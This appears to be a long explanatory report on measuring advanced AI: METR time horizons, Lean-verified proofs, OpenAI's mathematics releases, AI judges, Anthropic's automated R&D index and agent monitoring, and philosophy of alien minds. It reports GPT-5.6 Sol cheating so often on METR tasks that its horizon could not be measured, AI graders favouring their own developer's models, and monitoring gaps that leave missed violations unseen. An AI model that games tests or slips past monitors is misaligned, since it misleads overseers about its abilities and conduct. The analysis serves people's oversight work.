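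To calculate the horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes a person. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result is reliable only if METR has enough tasks near and beyond that length.

Timing people on such tasks is expensive. A 270-hour task takes one person nearly seven working weeks. If METR paid $100 an hour and timed three people on each of 20 such tasks, it would spend $1.62 million, and some of the people might give up or fail. METR said in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

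A month later, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got the three very different values already mentioned, depending only on how it counted cheating. The table also gives the uncertainty of each value.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
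| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Well beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. The values are so far apart because only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If METR counts the cheating attempts as successes, the model appears to succeed on tasks near the end of the range, and METR has to guess where it would start to fail. If METR leaves them out, several of the most informative long tasks have no data.

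None of these ways of scoring cheating is clearly right for measuring capability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares METR to someone whose scale reads 130 pounds when they are barefoot and over 3,000 pounds when they wear boots, and who should therefore doubt the scale.

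Since METR considered none of the values robust, it judged the model by the long-term trend in AI capabilities and by other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it relied on the developer for the scores and assumed that the new model followed the trend. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra by early October 2026.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

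Mathematicians can mark some work without an answer key. They write the claim in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a person or model writes a proof in the same language. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The examiner does not need to be able to find the proof or even follow it.

A successful check shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. For example, mathematicians believe that for every number, there is a pair of larger primes that differ by 2, but nobody has proved it. If someone writing this in Lean left out the requirement that the primes be larger, the formal statement would require only that some pair of primes differ by 2. Lean would then accept a proof that used 3 and 5.

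People can guard against this by reading the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a problem about distances between points that an OpenAI model resolved. The written proof was 18 pages, while a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the written proof could cite. Someone has to check the statement and the definitions it uses, but nobody has to read the whole Lean proof.

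A Lean proof also does not show that the written paper accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with an easy theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. They asked the model to put this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

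In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 writing and verifying it in Lean.

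Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof and the written proof differ. At one step, the paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the corresponding Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. At another, the Lean version uses a different argument and reaches a different bound. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two separate proofs.

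A mismatch between a paper's explanation and the argument the kernel checked may not matter to an examiner who only wants to know whether the model proved the theorem. It matters a good deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper. Because they cannot assume that the two match, they may know that the theorem is true without having a reliable account of why. The verdict that the model proved the theorem follows the standard that people set, but people can trace that verdict only as far as the kernel's approval.

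Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. They rank the task as harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and which no program can solve in every case. Their result concerns all possible texts, so it does not prevent an expert from checking the translation of one particular paper.

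### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. An unreleased model produced the results. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. If the two sources count problems in the same way, OpenAI published results on about one in eleven.

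OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Mowshowitz notes that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, although a single mistake led to all three withdrawals.

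At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a machine-checked proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof.

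People have to read those results, and the quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

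The number of manuscripts also makes checking them difficult. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each one, all 722 would take more than 14 years of full-time work. OpenAI says the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, one of its commercial products. It may therefore take a long time to confirm which results are correct, and incorrect ones may circulate in the meantime.

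Lean cannot establish whether a result is new either. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof. OpenAI claimed that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Readers can therefore be misled about how much the model discovered itself, even when the proof is valid.

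Infobae also reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the October problems, because they were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of the questions as well as answering them, and people were left to decide afterwards whether those questions were worth asking.

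Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would make the release much more useful as a measure of capability. Solving 372 of 4,000 hard problems is a different achievement from solving 372 of 4,000 that include many neglected and easy ones, and outsiders need to see the failures to tell which the model did.

OpenAI relied more on outside experts for its next results, which it announced on 26 October. One was a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how quickly any computer program can solve certain puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that the three specialists who will check it include two of the researchers who helped develop the hypothesis in 1999. Both the written proof and a Lean version are public. OpenAI has not released its 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem.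 A committee of five physicists is examining the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before it is released, so nobody else can check it yet.

### Unsolved problems as a test

An unsolved problem has no answer key that could be wrong or leak. Epoch AI uses such problems in two benchmarks. For one of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, it writes a program for each problem, called a verifier, to check proposed solutions. One problem is to find a curve with certain rare properties. Nobody knows of such a curve, but the verifier could test any candidate.

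Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer when Epoch AI last described the arrangement. Access to a verifier is less worrying than access to an answer key, because a verifier checks solutions without supplying them. A company could still use a verifier to reward a model during training. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that when a verifier accepts an AI's solution, Epoch AI waits for a mathematician to confirm it before adding it to the main count.

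The other benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, uses 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes several protections against the failures discussed above. Bloom checked the Lean statements that Epoch AI had produced with the help of AI. The statements for the other 50 problems came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. A separate program compares each submission with the original statement, so a model cannot pass by proving an easier claim. The model has no internet access. Examiners still have to trust the kernel, the comparison program and the isolated computer that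 runs both.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first official test, or 3%. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and the model solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test. Luck played a part, since Astra solved one of the five problems in all six attempts but two others in only one of three attempts.

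By 29 October, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the problems, many of them answered at once in OpenAI's release of 6 October. These solutions do not count as benchmark scores, because outsiders chose their own budgets and methods, but they show how quickly such a test can lose its usefulness. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI plans to compare future models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training ended, so there will be fewer and fewer problems to use.

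The benchmark also has the opposite problem to saturation, because it cannot rank the four models that scored zero. A zero might mean that a model has no useful ideas about a problem, or that it found a proof but could not write it in Lean for $300. Bloom also cannot know in advance how hard an unsolved problem is. Some old problems are open because experts have repeatedly failed to solve them, and others because few people have tried.

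### When only experts can judge

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It describes a challenge of ten research problems whose authors had already solved them. These authors are unusually good judges because they know a working answer and where a plausible argument is likely to fail.

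The people who write a question may favour their own approach to it. Examiners could reduce that bias by hiding which work came from an AI and adding reviewers who had no part in setting the question. They would still need people who understand the subject well enough to recognise a good answer and have time to look for flaws.

### Where checking is easier than producing

Work remains easiest to check when people can state exactly what would count as success before they see an answer. The table roughly orders kinds of work from easiest to hardest to check.

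| Kind of work | How an examiner can check it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object with known properties, such as the factors of a number | Run a short program on the object | Whether the object was worth finding |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Run the kernel | Whether the statement is the intended one, whether the result is new, and whether it matters |
| Writing software | Run automatic tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
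| Writing a proof in ordinary language | Ask experts to read it | Every step, as well as the result's importance |
| Doing experimental research | Repeat the experiment or analysis | Whether the experiment answers the question |
| Giving advice on long-term policy | Wait for the outcome, which may have other causes | Almost everything, including what counts as a good outcome |

The order depends on the task. A three-line proof in ordinary language is easier to check than a large program, and repeating a cheap experiment may be easier than reading a difficult paper. But a fast computer helps much more in the first three rows than in the last three, where an examiner has to understand the work or wait for its effects.

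Developers can also use automatic checks to reward a model during training, so models may improve fastest on work that is easy to verify. If so, high scores in mathematics and programming will overstate how well the same models do research or give policy advice, where results are hardest for people to check.

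## How much of the judging is done by AI, and can it be trusted?

AI models now mark benchmark answers, help people write test questions, monitor other models and rate the progress of AI research. Examiners use them mainly because expert judgement is slow and expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Each comparison took an expert over an hour on average, so the 1,980 comparisons OpenAI collected for each model amount to about a year of full-time work for one person. OpenAI also trained an AI grader, which was faster and cheaper but agreed with the experts only part of the time.

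### The case for machine judges

*Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) argued that machines should replace people as judges of machine intelligence, especially for answers that take skill to check, such as the translation of a poem. Human judges of such work are often biased or inconsistent, there are too few of them, and training improves them only up to a point. They are also easy to fool. People trying to tell news articles by the language model GPT-3 from human-written ones were right about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing.

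Hernández-Orallo modeled his machine judge on generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes imitation pictures, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. He proposed a machine tester that would choose each question based on the system's earlier answers. It would look for ones the system has about an even chance of getting right, because very easy and very hard questions provide little information. He also wanted to drop the human baseline wherever possible. It makes more sense to measure a self-driving car by its accident rate than by its resemblance to an average driver.

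The comparison with picture-making programs has a weakness. The program that judges the pictures can learn from its mistakes because the training software has a record of which pictures are real, but there is no automatic way to check a verdict on an essay or a research plan. A diagnosis of brain cancer, one of Hernández-Orallo's own examples, can be checked, because doctors can wait to see whether the patient develops the disease. His case for machine judges is much stronger for tasks where the verdict can be checked independently.

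### Where AI judges already work

The easiest job for an AI judge is comparing an answer with an answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions with short or multiple-choice answers. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, OpenAI's o3-mini model extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the correct one. The maintainers note that scores can vary slightly depending on the judge and its instructions.

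Grading is harder in GDPval because there is no answer key. The grader compares two pieces of work, such as two slide decks, and picks the better one. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as a lack of internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute for them.

AI judges also check for cheating. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of consumer tasks for AI agents, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for two graders. One marks the work against a list of requirements. It can check the agent's claims against a record of what the agent changed in the test environment, which makes it much harder to deceive. The other checks whether the agent used the environment's internal controls, which a real website would not normally expose, and gives it zero if it did. Both graders run on the same model, so they may miss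 the same problems.

Test writers have used AI for years. Hernández-Orallo describes SWAG, a 2018 benchmark in which a program wrote plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and people then checked them. OpenAI's GPT-4o influenced which jobs the GDPval benchmark covers. It classified each occupation's tasks as digital or not, and an occupation qualified only if at least 60% were digital. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks that experts submitted, but the experts could ignore the models' suggestions, and at least three people reviewed each task.

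Developers can also train a model using an AI judge's scores as rewards. As with any imperfect reward, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the judge may be less reliable at judging that model than any other.

### How closely AI judges agree with people

Patwardhan and colleagues found that average agreement between GDPval's AI grader and a human expert was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. They scored a verdict in favor of the AI's work as 1, a verdict in favor of the professional's as 0, and a tie as 0.5, then calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores.

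Tossing a coin would score 50% on this measure. The experts did about 21 points better than that and the AI grader about 16, so the difference of about five points between them is larger than it looks. The experts' score is low too, which suggests that much of this work has no single correct verdict.

The AI grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts less than average when it judged work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own answers, which Panickssery and colleagues had documented in 2024. Part of the drop occurs because strong models' work is harder to tell from a professional's, so human experts also agree with each other less about it. But the grader came closest to the human level of agreement on models from other developers, which suggests that difficulty does not explain the whole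 drop. Agreement figures alone do not show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a broader version of self-preference, in which judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. One of its judges, Google's Gemma 2, assessed 38 models from several developers. The study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a serious problem because a judge that shares a model's misconception will tend to accept the resulting wrong answer. However, the models tested are now old, and the trend may not have continued.

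Student exams are convenient for testing AI judges because people already mark them. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared four models with expert markers. A Gemini model with a detailed marking scheme had the highest correlation with the experts, 0.888, and such a scheme helped all four models. None of them fully reproduced the experts' pattern of marks, particularly at the top of the scale. This is a drawback when judging leading AI systems, because ranking them depends on differences between very good answers. A high correlation can also hide a bias, since a judge that gave every paper five points more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

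Such results may not carry over from one exam to another. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, its instructions and the institution. The definition of good agreement also matters. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) measures the average gap between the AI's total and the mean of two human markers' totals, then compares it with the average gap between the two humans. This comparison slightly favours the AI, because the mean of two markers is more stable than either marker alone. If the AI's errors were independent of the humans' and just as large, its gap would be about 13% smaller than theirs, so an AI that only equalled the human gap would be a less consistent marker than a person.

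### How a biased judge changes a ranking

An invented example shows how much an AI judge's bias can matter. Models A and B each answer 1,000 questions and get 600 right. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers from both. It also accepts 40% of A's wrong answers, perhaps because they resemble its own mistakes, but only 10% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the judge accepts | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
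| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 160 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Reported score | 73% | 61% |
| True score | 60% | 60% |

Model A appears to lead model B by 12 points, although the two are equally good. The judge is right about 81% of A's answers and 93% of B's, or 87% overall. A developer could truthfully advertise the judge as 87% accurate, and readers would not know that the ranking was wrong.

Examiners can correct the scores by having experts mark a small random sample of answers, say 200 from A and 200 from B. On average, the experts will find that the judge accepted 32 of A's wrong answers and rejected 6 of its right ones. The judge accepted 26 too many overall, or 13% of the sample, so the examiners subtract 13 points from A's score. For B, the judge will on average have accepted 8 wrong answers and rejected 6 right ones, so the examiners subtract 1 point. Both corrected scores come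 to 60%.

A real sample will differ somewhat from these averages. The table shows the 95% margins of error, assuming the judge has marked enough answers that its own score has almost no sampling error.

| Method | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human-marked answers, without the judge | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Judge's score, corrected with 200 human-marked answers | ±5.8 points | ±3.7 points |

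The judge helps a good deal with B, where it makes few mistakes, and only a little with A. The margin for the difference between the two corrected scores is about 6.8 points, which is small enough to show that A's 12-point lead is false but too large to detect a real lead of 3 points. Reducing A's margin to 2 points would take about 1,660 human-marked answers. If each took an hour to mark, as in GDPval, that would again be most of a year's work.

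Each model also needs its own sample. If the examiners used B's sample to correct A's score, they would subtract 1 point instead of 13 and report 72%. The judge here is right more often than either model. When a judge isn't right more often than the model it is marking, Hardt's limit applies, and the judge can at best halve the amount of human marking.

The correction fails when experts cannot mark a random sample. Suppose they can mark only the easier half of A's answers. A is right 60% of the time in both halves, but the judge accepts 20% of its wrong answers in the easier half and 60% in the harder half. The experts will find the judge's score 5 points too high in the half they can mark. If they subtract 5 points from the judge's score on the whole test, they will report 68%, which is 8 points too high.

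The experts could also be fooled by the same wrong answers as the judge. If they agreed with the judge on every answer, the sample would seem to confirm the score of 73%, with a calculated margin of error close to zero. The examiners would then be very confident in a wrong score. For some work, experts may not agree on what counts as right. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, people struggle to judge tasks lasting weeks or months, even when other people did the work.

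### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic uses AI judges to measure how much AI contributes to its own research and development (R&D). Its R&D Automation Index rates different kinds of work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Epoch AI developed the scale. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

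Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the ratings draw on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also recognises that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends largely on how closely a person directed the work, which a rater has to infer from written records. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work in August. A rater that correctly assigned 95% of that work to AL4, but also wrongly assigned about 9% of the rest to AL4, would report that Claude led 26%.

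The February figure makes this explanation less likely. If the rater had wrongly assigned 9% of other work to AL4 in February, the index would have been about 9%, but it was less than 1%. A constant tendency to overrate Claude therefore cannot explain the rise. The rater's error could still have grown, because by August most of the work was close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic used the same model and instructions to rate both months.

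Anthropic could test the figure by asking people to rate a random sample. The staff who did the work could rate it because they know how much direction they gave, and outside evaluators could rate the same items without seeing Claude's ratings. With 200 items, the margin of error would be about 6 points. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) checked AI ratings of tasks from a US database of occupations in a similar way, using four people's ratings of a random sample of 200 tasks. The study used their average as a benchmark but did not call it the truth, which was sensible because the tasks had no independently correct rating.

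Some outside evidence suggests that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report on a METR review from November 2026. After studying about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing employees, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI assistance was much of the reason. But METR measured the speed of progress, so its estimate does not confirm the 26%.

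METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so even this outside review may reveal little about work that is hard to grade automatically. Anthropic also redacted parts of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

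### Who judges the judge?

People who use a second AI to check an AI judge need a reason to trust the second one, and adding a third raises the same question. This regress is a good objection to any system in which each AI judge gets its authority from another.

The regress stops when somebody can check a verdict without relying on another judge's opinion. An examiner might run the software, wait for a patient's test results or use the kernel that checks formal proofs. Hernández-Orallo adds that a tester does not always need to be more capable than the system it tests. For example, it can invent a rule and generate a puzzle from it, so it knows the answer without solving the puzzle.

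Human marks can also stop the regress, but how well they do so depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether people find a letter clear, readers' opinions are part of what the examiners want to know. But engineers marking a bridge design for safety may all be wrong, so the human-marked sample is only as reliable as their expertise.

Another reply is to use several judges from different developers. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers, and the majority decides. The majority will accept only 2.8% of wrong answers if the judges' mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they all make the same mistakes. Voting also helps little when the judges are poor, since three independent judges that each accept 40% of wrong answers will together accept about 35%.

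A mixed panel is still worth having because it should reduce the advantage that a judge gives to its own developer's models. But *Great Models Think Alike* gives a reason to doubt that different developers' models make independent mistakes. Examiners can measure how much the judges' mistakes overlap only by comparing the judges with human marks or some other reliable answer, since judges can agree and still be wrong. In a separate part of the *Execution and Evaluation* audit, two newer or older AI models rated 500 tasks. On 30 tasks, the two models agreed with each other but differed materially from the original AI ratings. This identified ratings that needed a closer look but could not show which were right.

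A third reply is debate, in which two models argue for opposite verdicts and a person decides between them. A person who might never find the fault in a long program alone can easily run the program on an input that one debater says will crash it. Debate works well when the dispute depends on a point that the person can check. It does not help if both models have missed the fault, and if the dispute has no such point, the more persuasive model may win. Debate can therefore allow people to mark more work, but some work will remain beyond them.

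### When delegation leaves people in control

People keep control of an AI judge by regrading a random sample of its work. The sample must be large enough to reveal errors that would change a decision, and people must be able to overrule or replace the judge. OpenAI did most of this with GDPval's grader. It compared the grader with experts, published its weaknesses and kept expert comparison as the recommended method.

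People have much less opportunity to check Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. About 30,000 agents work on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Raj reports that an automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. According to Business Today, this system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. If both figures describe the same flags, people see roughly one transcript in one to two million through this process.

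By reading the 50 escalated cases, people can find the system's false alarms but not the violations it missed. To find those, they would also have to read transcripts the system did not flag, and a small sample would not be enough because serious violations may be very rare. If people read 200 random transcripts and found no violations, they could be confident only that fewer than about 1.5% contained one, which could still mean up to 750,000 out of 50 million. A better check is to plant violations written by people and count how many the system catches, although agents may misbehave in ways nobody thought to plant.

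Companies also have a strong incentive to delegate more of the judging to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes so much code. An AI reviewer could remove the bottleneck, but engineers would lose control if they read only the code it selected for them.

People could also lose control by letting one AI judge approve its replacement. If a company chooses its next AI reviewer by how often each candidate agrees with the current one, a candidate that makes the same mistakes will have an advantage over one that corrects them.

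## Could a mind be too unlike ours for us to recognise?

Examiners who mark a system's answers assume that it is giving answers. If a mind were unfamiliar enough, they might not know which of its actions were answers, or even notice that there was a mind to test. Philosophers disagree about whether such a mind is possible. Most of their arguments concern animals, extraterrestrials and speakers of unknown languages, and many predate modern AI.

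Recognising a mind can mean detecting that something has one, or understanding what it thinks, wants or feels. Most cat owners are sure their cat has a mind but understand only part of what goes on in it.

The standard illustration is Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961). A single ocean covers most of a planet whose orbit around two suns should be unstable, but the ocean corrects it. The ocean also builds enormous structures from its own substance, and scientists can never get it to repeat a reaction. Later it produces living copies of people from the researchers' memories. After generations of study, the scientists still cannot say what the ocean wants, and some doubt that it thinks at all. Keeping the orbit stable looks purposeful, but it may not be evidence of a mind, since a thermostat also keeps something stable and few people think a thermostat has one.

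### Three kinds of unlikeness

A mind could differ from a human mind in its body and behaviour, in its concepts, or in its experience.

| Kind of unlikeness | Example | What people might be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Body and behaviour | A creature that takes a century to make one movement | Notice that it is acting for a reason |
| Concepts | A speaker who classifies things in ways no human language can express | Translate its thoughts |
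| Experience | A bat, which perceives its surroundings through echoes | Imagine what its life is like |

Each kind of difference can occur without the others. An alien visitor with twelve legs and no face might bargain and tell jokes in perfect English. In *AI Mimics and AI Children*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people would reasonably regard visiting aliens as conscious. A strange body alone is therefore unlikely to stop people from recognising a mind, unless its behaviour is too slow, too fast or too spread out for them to see a pattern. Humans may be unable to imagine what a bat experiences, but anyone who watches a bat chase a moth can tell what the bat wants.

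### The space of possible minds

Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, rejected the idea that a single line divides things with minds from things without. He proposed that researchers compare different mental abilities and the designs that produce them. According to Ball (2022), in an extract from *The Book of Minds*, Sloman wanted this study to draw on animal cognition and computer systems as well as human psychology. Mind Matters (2022) quotes his prediction that the space of possible minds would have "not two but many extremes". The simplest mechanisms in that space might include thermostats, which people would not normally compare to minds.

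The computer scientist Murray Shanahan took up Sloman's phrase in his essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016). In the opening (reproduced in RealClearBooks' *Conscious exotica*, 2020), he puts on the map creatures that could have evolved on Earth but did not. The map covers what is possible, so they belong on it even if humans are alone in the universe.

Shanahan then compares minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A person is high on both and a brick is low on both. A robot that imitated people perfectly but experienced nothing would be high only on human-likeness. Conscious exotica are beings with a considerable capacity for consciousness but very little human-likeness. Shanahan calls the region beyond them the void of inscrutability, where beings would be so strange that people could not tell whether they were conscious. Closer To Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights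 from Disembodied Minds* reports that he has since asked whether any coherent idea of consciousness could fit chatbots, which have no bodies, and that he would place such a case at the edge of the void.

The two axes usefully separate resemblance from consciousness, but the human-likeness axis combines very different things. The twelve-legged visitor and a humanoid robot with untranslatable concepts might get the same score for opposite reasons. The axis also measures every mind by its distance from a human one. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Ball (2026) argues that people need to stop treating the human mind as the standard for all others if they want to understand their own minds or imagine different ones.

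The case for unrecognisable minds needs an argument about human limits, because even an infinite number of possible minds could all be recognisable to us. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. But infinitely many minds could differ only in which whole number each was thinking of, and people could recognise all of them.

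### Nagel's argument from experience

*What Is It Like to be a Bat?* (Nagel, 1974) gives the best-known argument of that kind. Nagel holds that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes, which is unlike any human sense. A person who imagines having webbed arms, eating insects and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for that person to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

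People can form a rough idea of a bat's experience. They can suppose that it feels hunger, fear and pain, and that its sonar is a kind of three-dimensional perception. But Nagel believes each of these experiences also has a specific character that people cannot conceive. He cannot fully imagine the experiences of someone deaf and blind from birth either, so the problem is one of degree and also exists between people.

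Nagel chose bats because nobody seriously doubts that a mammal has experiences, whereas people are less sure about flounders and wasps. People can therefore recognise that a bat has a mind without fully understanding it. Nagel went further, claiming that if there is conscious life on other planets, some of it probably has experiences that people could not describe even in the most general terms.

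Nagel argues that it can make sense to believe in facts that nobody can describe. In his example, intelligent Martians try to imagine being human and fail because of the structure of their own minds. They might decide that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. Humans know that this would be a mistake, because they know what it is like. Humans would make the same mistake if they denied that bats or Martians had rich experiences just because they could not describe them.

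The reversal shows that failing to imagine an experience is poor evidence that it does not exist. It does not show how many such experiences there are, or that anything besides humans and other animals has them. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Blast Human 'Terrocentrism' in Bombshell Paper* describes a related 2026 argument by Schwitzgebel and Pober that if consciousness exists beyond Earth, it is unlikely to be limited to organisms that resemble humans. This argument does not show that consciousness exists beyond Earth.

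Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, doubts Nagel's assumption that there must be a yes-or-no answer to whether a thing is conscious. Most people share this assumption, although they would not say the same about whether a painting is beautiful. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Shanahan suggests looking at how people use words such as "conscious", and doubts that there must always be a hidden fact behind them. He also expects that abilities found together in humans will occur separately in machines, so a machine might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. If he is right, there may be no definite answer to whether some strange beings are conscious, and so no hidden experience for people to miss.

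People can judge how well a bat hunts even if they cannot know what its experience is like. The neuroscientist Anil Seth stresses in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness and intelligence are different things, and that consciousness is not mainly about what a system does. A mind whose experience people could not understand might still have abilities they could easily measure. To be unrecognisable as an intelligence, it would also have to differ from us in its concepts or behaviour.

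### Davidson's argument from interpretation

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people could never find a mind with radically different concepts. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience, and some philosophers and linguists have claimed that different cultures or scientific eras have schemes that nobody can translate into each other. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, noted that these writers tend to explain the untranslatable schemes in their own language. His main argument has five steps:

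1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language. Two speakers have different schemes only if nobody can translate one's language into the other's.
2. To translate a speaker's words, an interpreter must know a good deal about what the speaker believes. But to know what the speaker believes, the interpreter must understand the words.
3. The interpreter can get started only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, then matching each sentence to the circumstances in which the speaker accepts it. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.
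4. If the method works, the interpreter has found a speaker who shares most of the interpreter's beliefs. If it fails completely, the interpreter has no good evidence that the sounds are a language.
5. The interpreter can therefore never be in a position to judge that a speaker's concepts or beliefs are radically different.

Davidson illustrates the method with a companion who watches a ketch sail by and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls differ in the position of one mast. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he is less likely to have misjudged the mast's position than to be using the word "yawl" differently. The interpreter changes the translation to avoid attributing an unlikely belief to him.

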